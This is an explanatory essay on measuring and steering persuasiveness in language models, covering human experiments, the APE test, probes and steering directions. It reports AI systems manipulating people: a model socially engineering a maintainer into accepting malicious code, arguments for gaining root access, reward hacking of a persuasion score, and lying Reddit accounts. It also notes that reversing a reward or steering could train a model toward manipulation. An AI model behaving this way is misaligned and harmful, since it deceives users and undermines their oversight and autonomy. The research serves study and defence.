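# Measured persuasiveness in AI models as a means of control and as a training target

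## The argument and the terms it depends on

Large language models are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language. People ask them about vaccines, investments and elections, and the replies can change what those people believe or do. Researchers call this persuasion, as they do when one human changes another's mind. In the experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI systems were reliably more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind team (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) notes that several AI developers now mention harmful manipulation in the documents they publish alongside new models.

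Measuring whatever makes a model good at persuasion seems like a natural first step toward controlling it, but the measure would also provide a training target. If developers can find that quantity, they can monitor it and bring it down. Someone who wants a more persuasive model could use the same measure to train for a higher score, and an automated training process could drive the score to dangerous levels in ways nobody planned.

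A persuasion measure is any number meant to track how persuasive a model is. "Parameter" would be a misleading name for it, because in machine learning a parameter is one of the billions of adjustable numbers that make up a model, and there is no reason to expect any single one of them to control persuasiveness.

One simple proposal is to measure persuasiveness using conversations that AI companies already have. Some users start a chat by stating a view and saying they are willing to change it. The chatbot argues the other side, and a small share of those users eventually write that it has convinced them. With enough chats on the same issue, a company could compare its models by how many exchanges each one needs before users say they are convinced.

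The data would take almost no effort to collect, but the count leaves out everyone the model failed to convince. A model that wins over one user in a hundred within two exchanges would therefore rank above one that wins over half its users in six. Users who say they have an open mind probably also differ from users in general, and people sometimes concede a point to be polite or to end the conversation. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, describe an OpenAI test called "Make Me Say", in which one AI system has to get the other party to say a codeword without arousing suspicion. A system could win that game without changing the other party's opinions.

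A sceptic might doubt that training for persuasion would get very far. Current models learn about people mostly from human writing, with some further feedback based on human preferences. That may teach a model to predict what someone will believe, but it gives the model little practice in changing their mind. The sceptic would argue that paying enough people to practise on would cost too much and that cheaper substitutes, such as other AIs playing the listener, would be poor, so even very advanced AI would still have poor social skills.

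The sceptic could be wrong if general intelligence produces social skill without practice, or if a model can persuade without much social skill, by knowing more than the listener and saying it faster. The 2026 experiments fit the second possibility. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* attributes the AI's advantage to delivering large quantities of information rapidly, and after coaching, the human experts could tie an AI restricted to human speed and message length. The stored chats also weaken the sceptic's point about cost, since ordinary users already supply a crude form of the missing practice data for free.

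The argument consists of four claims: researchers can measure persuasiveness; developers can use the measure to suppress it; developers, or anyone else with access, can use the measure to increase it; and training that rewards users' agreement or approval can increase it by accident. Any of these could be true without the others. A measure might work for monitoring but be useless for suppression if lowering the score also made the model worse at explaining things. Training could increase persuasiveness by accident even if nobody finds a good measure, because training can reward a trait that no one has identified.

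### Persuasion, manipulation and sycophancy

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) defines a persuasion attempt as any content with the apparent goal of shaping, reinforcing or changing a person's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions. A chatbot that gives a smoker reasons to quit has made an attempt even if the smoker is not persuaded. An attempt succeeds if the listener's views or intentions shift toward its goal. Researchers often measure success as a belief shift, the change in the listener's stated belief toward the position the model argues for, compared where possible with a control group. If smokers who talk to the chatbot rate quitting ten points higher on a 100-point scale, and a control group rates it four points higher over the same period, the belief shift is six points.

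Kowal and colleagues study attempts to persuade, partly because a message that fails with one person may work on another, and partly because it would be unethical to test a terrorist recruitment pitch on real people. They had AI models talk to simulated users instead, and many of the models argued for harmful positions when told to.

How often a model tries to manipulate people can be a poor guide to how much it influences them. Akbulut and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal in conversations about public policy. In one condition they also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and in the other they told it not to deceive. An AI judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies in the first condition and 8.8% in the second. Both versions influenced participants more than static information cards did on most outcomes, but the researchers found no significant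 difference between the two versions. In conversations about finance and health, the model with manipulative instructions did do better on some outcomes.

Persuasion also differs in how it works, and El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion gives a person relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, as when a fitness coach cites the proven health benefits of exercise. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to subvert or degrade the person's decision-making. The same coach would be manipulating a client by shaming their body. Deception, which plants a false belief, is one form of manipulation, but people can also manipulate without deceiving, by playing on someone's emotions. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, says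 more simply that persuasion, unlike manipulation, offers reasons that people can inspect and reject.

The distinction is hard to apply in practice, as El-Sayed and colleagues concede, because the coach may do both in one session. It also doesn't separate good results from bad ones. They distinguish harm from the process of manipulation, which damages a person's autonomy whatever happens next, from harm in the outcome, which rational persuasion can also cause. For example, an AI system might give someone good reasons to eat a healthier diet, and that person might then develop an eating disorder.

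Honest evidence and a scare story can get the same score on a measure of belief shift if they move the listener equally far. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because the changes it records may come from either kind of influence.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, such as by confirming wrong arithmetic because the user seems sure of it. It may be connected to persuasion, even though a sycophantic model gives in to the user's view rather than changing it. El-Sayed and colleagues list sycophancy among the features that help a model build trust and rapport, which make people more receptive to whatever it says next, whether or not it is honest. Agreement can also strengthen a view the user already holds, which falls within their definition of persuasion. However, a finding of more sycophancy in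 an experiment does not by itself establish that there was more persuasion.

### How researchers read and change a model

Training sets a model's parameters, also called weights. When the model reads or writes text, it uses those weights to compute many intermediate numbers, called activations. The activations vary with the text, and researchers with access to the model can record them.

Suppose a researcher records a model's activations while it writes flattering replies, and again while it writes plain ones. The average difference between the two recordings is a list of numbers. If that pattern reliably accompanies flattery, researchers call it a direction, because a list of numbers can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions.

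A probe is a simple classifier that detects a trait or state from a model's activations without changing the model. To steer a model, an operator changes its activations while it writes, adding the flattery direction to get more flattery or subtracting it to get less. Steering may fail even when the probe is accurate, because the probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies the trait, such as exclamation marks.

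Fine-tuning, unlike steering, changes a model's weights. It trains an existing model further on chosen examples, such as a few thousand frank replies to overconfident users. Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but without correct answers to copy. The model produces replies, each reply receives a score called the reward, and training adjusts the model toward replies that score higher. Because human ratings are slow to collect, developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict the score that people would give.

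Reward hacking occurs when training raises a model's score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. For example, if a company used the exchange count from stored chats as the reward, the model might learn to plead with users to type that they were convinced.

A proposal by El-Sayed and colleagues for reducing manipulation shows how control and training target overlap. A classifier that detects fearmongering or scapegoating could filter a model's replies before users read them. It could also act as a reward model in training that makes replies less manipulative. A developer who reversed the sign of that reward would be using the same classifier to train for more manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues also note that human raters may fail to notice manipulation, or may even rate it favourably because of the mechanisms it uses, such as sycophancy. Training on those ratings could therefore make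 a model more manipulative by accident.

### Three things a persuasion measure could track

A persuasion measure could be the shift in real listeners' beliefs, which researchers calculate by asking for their views before and after a conversation. This score depends on the audience, topic and setting as well as the model. Akbulut and colleagues ran their experiments in the UK, the US and India, and 22 of their 24 follow-up comparisons between India and the other two countries showed a significant difference. Their results also varied by topic. On public policy, the model that had only a goal was more effective than the information cards, but in the health conversations it was less likely than the cards to strengthen an existing preference. As for the setting, Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects in studies have not translated into persuasion in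 the real world.

The measure of persuasiveness could instead be a prediction of the listener's state. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025), researchers trained probes to detect whether the listener in a conversation had been persuaded, and the probes could identify when it happened. These probes read the activations of a model processing the conversation, so they detect how that model represents the listener, which may not match what the listener thinks.

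Alternatively, the measure could track a feature inside the speaking model, a direction that grows stronger when the model sets out to persuade and makes its replies more persuasive when an operator turns it up. Hopes of precise control depend most on this possibility because a developer could subtract such a direction. However, there may be no single direction to find if persuasion draws on varied abilities. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, treats it as a loose family of abilities that includes arguing with one person, building relationships, capturing attention and deceiving. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that a single neuron in a model can respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes the search difficult even for narrower traits.

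Evidence for one of these measures does not carry over to another. A model may score well with listeners because it supplies a lot of facts. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that this mattered more than personalisation or model size. A high score for this reason does not suggest that the model has a separate persuasion feature, and a developer who wanted to lower the score might have to make the model less informative. A probe can detect when a listener is persuaded without showing what the speaker did to persuade them. A direction that makes replies sound more forceful might have no effect on real people, or might annoy them.

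Simulated listeners are not a reliable substitute for human ones. Kowal and colleagues report that efforts to match AI judgements of persuasiveness to human ones have had limited success. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their human participants with synthetic ones, the persuading model used manipulative tactics more often, probably because the synthetic participants behaved differently from people in conversation.

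### Why persuasion is dual-use

A capability is dual-use when it can serve both helpful and harmful ends. Helpful and harmful persuasion are unusually similar, because much of the difference between them depends on who chose the goal and whether the listener would endorse it.

Persuasive ability can be useful in a model that gives health advice. People seek out persuasion when they sign up for coaching or a weight-management programme, and Kowal and colleagues cite helping people quit smoking as a beneficial use. A model with no persuasive ability could list the risks of smoking, but it would be little help to a smoker who already knows them.

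Fraud draws on many of the same abilities. In a romance-baiting scam, the fraudster builds an emotional relationship with the victim, then steers them toward a fake investment platform. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) compares how well an AI agent and human operators build trust in such scams. Participants trusted the AI more and complied with its requests 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the humans.

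An assistant that helps patients keep taking their tablets also needs to earn trust, remember what people have said and choose the argument that suits them. El-Sayed and colleagues rate personalisation as a low risk in itself. They even see it as part of good rational persuasion. For example, reasons for taking a break from work should take account of a person's history of burnout. They add that the same kind of knowledge, such as knowing that someone is prone to anxiety, makes fearmongering more effective.

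A developer who trained a model to produce less belief shift would therefore weaken the smoking adviser along with the scammer. Reducing only manipulation is more attractive, but it requires a classifier that can recognise manipulation, and a scam that relies on weeks of apparent kindness may contain very few messages that look manipulative on their own.

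## How persuasion is measured in people

Most of the evidence on how much AI changes people's minds comes from one experimental design. Researchers recruit people online, usually for pay, and ask how strongly they agree with a statement, such as "the city should charge drivers to enter the centre", on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly split them into groups. One group talks to an AI that argues for the charge. A control group talks to an AI about something unrelated, such as cooking. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again.

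Assigning people to conversations at random should make the groups similar at the start, so a large difference between them at the end is probably due to the conversations. If people chose for themselves, those who chose to argue with a chatbot about road charges might already be wavering.

Suppose the first group's average rating rises from 40 to 52, while the average among the people who talked about cooking rises from 40 to 45. The cooking group's ratings may have risen because a report on air pollution was in the news that day. Or the researchers may have recruited only people who had rated the charge low, some of whom had just sat in traffic and answered more harshly than they normally would. Either would have raised the first group's ratings too, so the AI's arguments account for 12 − 5 = 7 points. Looking only at the first group would overstate the AI's effect here, but it can also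 understate it. If bad publicity had lowered the control group's average to 36 while the first group's stayed at 40, the first group's ratings would show no change, even though the AI had kept them 4 points higher than they would otherwise have been.

The 7 points are an average, so everyone might have moved a little, or one person in ten might have moved 70 points and the rest not at all.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models from four companies in survey experiments with 19,145 participants. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Experiments on people can therefore detect differences in persuasiveness between models, which is a minimum requirement for a useful measure.

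### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments that follow this pattern, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, supported the work. In the first three experiments, listeners rated one of ten positions on UK policy, then talked by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, or with an AI that chatted about a non-political topic. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. A typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes.

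The human persuaders came from five groups: members of the public, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters, debaters given extra coaching, and professional canvassers. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance and competed for £1,000 bonuses. The 19 canvassers had a week to prepare, earned £140 an hour, and had typically held about 10,000 persuasion conversations in their careers.

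In the first two experiments, the AI moved listeners 13.9 points further than the control chat did, and the debaters moved them 6.0 points less than the AI. The gap narrowed to 4.1 points after debaters used a coaching tool to practise against the same AI, review their own records and see what it would have written at key moments. In the third experiment, the canvassers moved listeners by 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than the AI. No individual human did better than the AI.

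The AI had an advantage in speed and length. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The researchers therefore tested a version that waited about as long as a debater and wrote about as much. This reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points, to the level of the coached debaters.

Slowing the AI down also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Listeners rated the slower version roughly 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, but ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far listeners' views moved. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers detected no remaining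 difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

The score in these experiments may therefore largely reflect how much information a model supplies. But the researchers had instructed every model to persuade by providing information, so the experiments don't show what a model would rely on if it were given no method, or if it were told to build a friendship first.

Claims did not have to be true to persuade, since the total number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate ones did. Listeners were also poor at spotting false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

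*Just the Facts* (2026) complicates the link between how much an AI says and how persuasive it is. The study tested several versions of an AI that argues people out of conspiracy theories. One version had to keep its replies as short as it could while still persuading people. It wrote about half as many words as the standard version and made 18 claims per conversation instead of 26, with no detectable loss of effect. Another version, which offered facts and counterarguments with no explicit aim to persuade, also did about as well as the standard one.

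These results can be reconciled. In the expert study, persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling added about the same amount. Going from 37 claims to 12 is about 1.6 halvings, while going from 26 to 18 is only about 0.5. If the same relationship held for conspiracy theories, the shorter replies would have reduced persuasion by about 1.5 points, too little for *Just the Facts* to detect reliably. Evidence seems to matter in both experiments, but each extra piece adds less.

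#### Donations and durability

Listeners give up nothing when they choose a rating on a scale, so the fourth experiment measured donations. The AI and 18 canvassers each tried to persuade listeners to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. On average, listeners who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, while those who talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more. Linch objects that the result is overstated, since decisions about fractions of a pound may not resemble real decisions about giving.

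More generally, ratings may not predict behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour, but the expert study cites it as evidence that an AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that information-dense conversations are less effective at moving people to political action. The model that shifts beliefs most might therefore not get the most petitions signed.

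The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers again surveyed 2,782 of the listeners from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about £1. A score recorded minutes after a conversation is therefore a poor guide to how much influence will remain a year later, although even 1.9 points is notable for a single 14-minute chat.

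### From the laboratory to ordinary use

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to a conversation and was paid for it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) instead tested persuasion that depended on the subject coming up. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the policy came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

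Eight weeks of quiet argument moved people by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as far. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If it were 30 points on a 100-point scale, the two effects would be about 1 and 11 points. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, Kalla puts the effects at 1 and 21 percentage points.

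A likely explanation for the weak effect of hidden persuasion is that a hidden persuader has to wait for someone to mention economic policy, while an open conversation guarantees a sustained argument on the subject. Stubborn participants can't be the reason, because the open conversation worked so well in the same experiment. Openness probably isn't the reason either, since warning participants in *Just the Facts* that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate.

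*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates two steps in persuasion, receiving a message and then accepting it. Laboratory experiments mostly measure acceptance, because their design ensures that participants receive the message. Tadepalli mentions a 2026 campaign in which only 1.7% of targeted voters replied to its AI text messages. If everyone who replied had moved by 10 points and no one else had moved, the average shift across all targeted voters would have been 0.17 points.

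Tadepalli calls persuasion in laboratory studies "easy-mode persuasion" and finds little sign that AI persuades people outside them. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the 2026 US midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending and did worse than the polls had predicted. Tadepalli also points to OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

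This evidence is weaker against the laboratory findings than it first appears. Some of it concerns advertisements made with AI, but the experiments found that AI persuades best in conversation. Polls can be wrong for many reasons. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns that used text messages to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them. Simon also thinks that attention is the main obstacle, but he cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, after accounting for the cost of reaching people.

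Election results would also not show influence over a few well-chosen people, such as the maintainers of an open-source project, and an attacker needs to persuade only one of them. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes an incident in which a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge used social engineering on the maintainer of an open-source project to get them to accept malicious code.

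Linch, writing for Forethought, sets out both sides and guesses that AI's persuasive ability, taken broadly, lies between that of a median human and a median professional. This is well below what the expert study alone would suggest, because Linch trusts the apparent lack of real-world effects more than the experiments, though with only moderate confidence.

Yet Linch also gives a reason to think that laboratory tests could underestimate how persuasive AI is. OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that its model GPT-4o wrote in the style of r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Their ratings placed GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile of human writers. Researchers in Zurich then secretly ran accounts with GPT-4o on the forum, and these reached about the 98th percentile. The two figures measure different things, so the gap is only suggestive. The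 secret accounts lied freely, posing for instance as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor. Linch calls the Zurich study unethical but thinks this brings it closer to real misuse, because people who use AI to manipulate others are unlikely to act ethically either.

The forum also attracts people who want an argument, and shoppers similarly arrive with a choice to make. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants browsed a real catalogue of e-books and picked one to keep, some with help from a chatbot that promoted sponsored titles. When the chatbot was free to persuade as it liked, 61.2% chose a sponsored book, well above the share when sponsored books merely appeared in search results or in the chat. So covert influence can work when users bring the AI a decision to make.

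On this evidence, a laboratory score is a reasonable guide to how well a model could persuade someone who asks it for help and keeps listening. It is less useful for predicting how far the model would shift public opinion, because that depends heavily on whether people start a conversation with it. People already ask chatbots about their health and savings, so the first situation is common enough to worry about.

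### Measuring willingness and manipulation

Experiments on people are slow, and some kinds of persuasion are too dangerous to try on anyone, so researchers also test whether a model would attempt to persuade. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test, the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE). Researchers instruct the model to persuade a user of a claim. A second AI plays the user, who starts with a given belief and replies over several turns. A third AI judges whether each of the persuader's messages contains a persuasion attempt.

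The test covers 600 topics in six categories. They range from harmless facts and opinions ("cake is better than pie") through controversial claims and conspiracy theories to statements that would undermine human control ("you should grant me root access to the system") and plainly criminal ones, such as kidnapping for ransom. Every model argued for the harmless topics, but results varied on the worst ones. Even Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models in mid-2025, tried to persuade in around 30% of those cases. GPT-4o refused on 10–40% of the criminal topics, but almost never refused after the researchers fine-tuned it to ignore its safety training.

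APE avoids the weakest part of simulated experiments, because its score does not depend on whether the simulated user changes its mind. The score can also change quickly when a developer corrects a model. After the researchers told Google about their findings, a later version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less willing to argue for extreme positions. This is an improvement, but refusing does not reduce a model's underlying ability to persuade, and the fine-tuned GPT-4o shows that someone else can remove the refusal.

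A test that scores attempts to persuade may also miss influence that nobody asked for. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports that spoken conversations with a language model shifted people's opinions relative to a control group, even when the model had no instructions to persuade. If a third AI reads such a conversation and finds only a balanced discussion, it will give a score of zero.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to measure harmful behaviour and its effect together. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on public policy, finance and health. Participants gave a rating from 0 to 100. They then either talked to the model for at least five turns or, in the control condition, turned over cards with written information. Afterwards they gave a second rating and faced two practical choices, one about whether to commit to an action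 in principle and one involving money.

The researchers gave one version of the model instructions to manipulate and another version only a hidden goal. Comparing the two let them separate how often a model manipulates when told to from how often it does so on its own initiative.

The control condition in the DeepMind study is unusual because the cards were also one-sided, chosen to favour one option. The study therefore measures how much a conversation adds to the effect of slanted reading material. In the design with a neutral chat about cooking, the score would include the full effect of the arguments. A small effect in the DeepMind study could still mean that the conversation was very persuasive, if the cards were nearly as persuasive.

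The frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict their effect on people. In the policy conversations described in the first section, more than three times as many manipulative replies brought no significant gain in influence. The team had hoped for a consistent link, which would have let developers count tactics in a model's replies before release and skip most of the human experiments.

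Some tactics may backfire, and others may work only on certain people. Or the facts in the conversation may have caused most of the belief shift in both conditions. Whatever the reason, counting tactics is still worthwhile for a developer who thinks manipulation is wrong even when it fails. But neither tactic counts nor APE can replace a measurement of belief shift.

### Scoring stored chats by "you convinced me"

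The proposal to rank models by how quickly users say they are convinced would avoid most of these drawbacks. It uses real conversations that people started for their own reasons, which laboratory studies lack. However, users saying they are convinced may not be good evidence that the model persuaded them.

Even if few unpersuaded users concede out of politeness, their false reports can outnumber the genuine ones. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 users who open a chat by stating a view and inviting the model to change it, the model might change 20 minds, and half of those users might say so, giving 10 genuine reports. If 2% of the other 980 type "OK, you've convinced me" to be nice or to move on, they add about 20 false reports. Two-thirds of the recorded successes would then be false.

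Insincere concessions are a problem even if a company only wants to compare models, because they probably wouldn't affect every model's score equally. People might concede more often to a warmer model out of politeness, or to a more tiresome one to make it stop. Either model could rise in the ranking without changing anyone's mind.

People may also yield more readily because they know they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants debated everyday questions, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed their partner was a human. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change its mind. A short chat that ends in agreement may therefore reflect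 the user's low expectations as much as the quality of the model's arguments, and measuring persuasiveness by counting exchanges would attribute the agreement entirely to the model.

Self-selection is a separate problem. Users who ask a chatbot to challenge them are more like the people who post on r/ChangeMyView, or Kalla's participants in the open conversation, than like someone who wants help with a spreadsheet. A score based on them would be weak evidence of covert influence on everyone else. Comparing models by this score could also be misleading, because different models attract different users. If students prefer one model and lawyers another, the students' model might look more persuasive only because students change their minds more easily.

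The score also doesn't measure whether the user ended up with a true belief, so correcting a mistake about vaccines and convincing someone of a false conspiracy would each count as one success. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Participants rated the AI that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and more collaborative than the one that debunked it, so adding a satisfaction rating would not fix this.

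The logs also wouldn't record how long a change lasted. Users type the phrase when the effect is likely to be near its peak, and in the expert study about 85% of the AI's effect had disappeared within months.

Leaving aside the question of consent, a company could fix much of this. It could randomly assign willing users to models, include those who left without comment, and ask everyone for a rating before the chat and again some weeks later, outside the conversation. It could give some users a chat on another subject as a control. This would be the standard experiment run on the company's own customers, with more realism and far more participants than a university could manage. The company would hardly need to rely on users saying "you convinced me", but it would still have to check the model's claims separately to know whether people had learned something or been misled.

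## Whether persuasion has an identifiable feature inside a model

Measuring persuasiveness through experiments on people takes hundreds of listeners, and researchers have to repeat the experiments for every new model. A feature inside the model that tracks persuasiveness would be much easier to measure, since a computer could score each reply as the model wrote it. Developers could also turn the feature down to make the model less persuasive, but this would work only if the feature causes persuasion and doesn't just accompany it.

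### Finding a direction

The usual candidate is a direction, the average difference in activations between a set of replies that shows a trait and a set that doesn't. A model processes text in a series of layers, each with its own activations, so researchers calculate the difference at one layer at a time:

direction = average with the trait − average without the trait

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applies this formula to 53 traits, from empathy to sarcasm. The researchers get the two sets by telling the model to show a trait and then telling it not to.

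A real layer produces thousands of numbers for each word, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Suppose two replies written to persuade give activations of (5, 6) and (7, 4), which average to (6, 5). Two neutral replies give (2, 2) and (4, 0), which average to (3, 1). The direction is the first average minus the second, (6 − 3, 5 − 1) = (3, 4).

To score a new reply, researchers project its activations onto the direction, which means measuring how far along the arrow they lie. They multiply the matching numbers, add the results and divide by the arrow's length, which here is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The average persuasive reply scores (6×3 + 5×4)/5 = 7.6, and the average neutral reply scores (3×3 + 1×4)/5 = 2.6. A new reply with activations of (5, 3) scores 5.4, just above the halfway point of 5.1, so it would count as a persuasion attempt. Steering uses the same arrow. Adding half of it to the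 new reply's activations gives (6.5, 5), which scores 7.9, slightly more than the average persuasive reply.

The subtraction picks up everything that differs on average between the two sets. If the persuasive replies are also longer, or more often about politics, the direction will partly track length or politics. Pairing replies that answer the same question helps.

Matched pairs can still point in different directions. In the example, (5, 6) minus (2, 2) and (7, 4) minus (4, 0) both equal (3, 4), so the two pairs point the same way. Two pairs that differed by (9, 0) and (−3, 8) would also average to (3, 4), although neither points that way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that how closely the pairs' directions match predicts how well steering works. Poor steering results can therefore mean that the examples were too mixed to produce a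 usable direction, even if the model has one.

### From reading a feature to showing that the model uses it

A direction that separates persuasive replies from neutral ones may only track something that accompanies persuasion, rather than make the replies persuasive.

The obvious way to test whether a direction inside a model controls a behaviour is to add or remove it and see whether the behaviour changes. According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), researchers expect adding such a direction to produce more of the behaviour and removing it to produce less. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) applies part of this test, adding and subtracting directions, to economic games. The researchers first score a model's replies by projection onto a direction, then steer the model and check whether its decisions change, such as how much money it shares with another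 player.

A probe can detect a behavior in a model's activations even when the probe's direction is of limited use for steering. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) describes earlier work that found this for sycophancy.

Even successful steering can mislead about what a feature normally does. Che and Li (2026) show this in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* with a feature that responds to names a model doesn't recognise. Earlier researchers had found that turning this feature up made the model decline to answer questions. Che and Li reproduced the effect on questions about unfamiliar films, players, songs and cities. Steering raised the share of non-answers from 33% to 79%, but it pushed the feature far above any value it takes on ordinary text. When they set the feature to a high value within its normal range, non-answers rose by only 1.5 percentage points,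 which is indistinguishable from no change. A large enough push can apparently trigger computations that the feature doesn't normally take part in.

The alternative is to swap a feature's values between matched inputs. Suppose a model answers a question about a famous film but declines to answer one about an obscure film. Researchers copy the feature's value from the obscure case into the famous one and measure how much of the difference in behaviour this reproduces. This tests whether the feature is enough to produce the behaviour, and copying the value the other way tests whether the model depends on the feature. A set of 147 features for matching verbs to singular or plural subjects passed both tests, with each swap accounting for about 95% of the natural difference. The feature for unrecognised names accounted for only 12% in one direction and 7% in the other.

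The two tests can also give different results. In one Llama model, Che and Li produced 89% of the difference by copying in a direction for unfamiliar names, but eliminated only 7% of it by taking that direction out. The model may have had other ways to produce the same behaviour. A developer who found a persuasion direction like this one could use it to make the model more persuasive, but removing it would do very little to make the model less persuasive.

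For persuasion, the test would use two versions of a prompt, one that leads the model to argue for road charges and one that leads it to describe them neutrally. Researchers would copy the candidate feature's value from the first case into the second and show people the replies the model then writes. If the feature is enough to make a reply persuasive, these altered neutral replies should shift beliefs much of the way that the real arguments do. Copying the neutral value into the persuasive case should remove much of the shift that the arguments produce.

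### Probes that read a conversation

The best-known attempt to find persuasion in a model's activations used probes, which are small classifiers, but no steering. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana recorded activations from Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, as it processed conversations in which one party tried to persuade another. They trained one probe to detect whether the attempt had succeeded and another to classify the persuader's strategy as an appeal to logic, emotion or credibility. They trained five more to classify the listener's personality, one for each of the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness.

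Each probe was a logistic regression rather than a difference between averages. Logistic regression fits a weight to each activation to separate the labelled examples as well as possible. The training set was small, with roughly 100 conversations per category, all written by GPT-4o.

The researchers tested the probes on two sets of dialogues. DailyPersuasion consists of conversations between AI agents, such as one in which a friend talks a reluctant gamer into volunteering at a food bank. In PersuasionForGood, one human tries to persuade another to donate to charity, and the records show who donated.

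On DailyPersuasion, the main outcome probe classified 91% of individual listener turns correctly and 95% of whole conversations. The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks because most of those conversations ended in successful persuasion. A cruder probe labelled most turns as successful persuasion and was right about only 68% of them, yet it classified 97% of whole conversations correctly.

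Instead of using a probe, researchers can ask a model in words whether the listener was persuaded. When they asked Llama-3.2-3B itself, its performance peaked at about the same turns as the probe's, and overall, probes could match prompting. The strategy probe did better than prompting, as its answers were usually closer to those of a stronger model, GPT-4.1-Nano. But this is a weak standard of correctness, because GPT-4 and a human agreed only modestly more often than chance when they labelled strategies in the same dialogues. For personality, no method was consistently best. The clearest advantage of probes was speed, because they can reuse activations that the model has already computed.

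In the human conversations, the signs of persuasion were clearest at about turns 8 to 12 of 20, when listeners usually said whether they would donate. In the AI-written conversations, the listener typically resisted until the last turn or two and then gave in. A probe trained and tested only on AI dialogues might therefore learn that persuasion happens at the end. It might also mistake politeness for agreement. In one human conversation, the probe's estimate fell sharply when the listener refused to donate, then rose again when the two wished each other a nice day.

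None of this isolates a feature that makes a speaker persuasive. Llama-3.2-3B was only reading other parties' conversations, and a model could detect when someone is persuaded without being able to persuade anyone itself. The strategy probe comes closer to the speaker, but it detects only the kind of appeal being made, not how effective it is.

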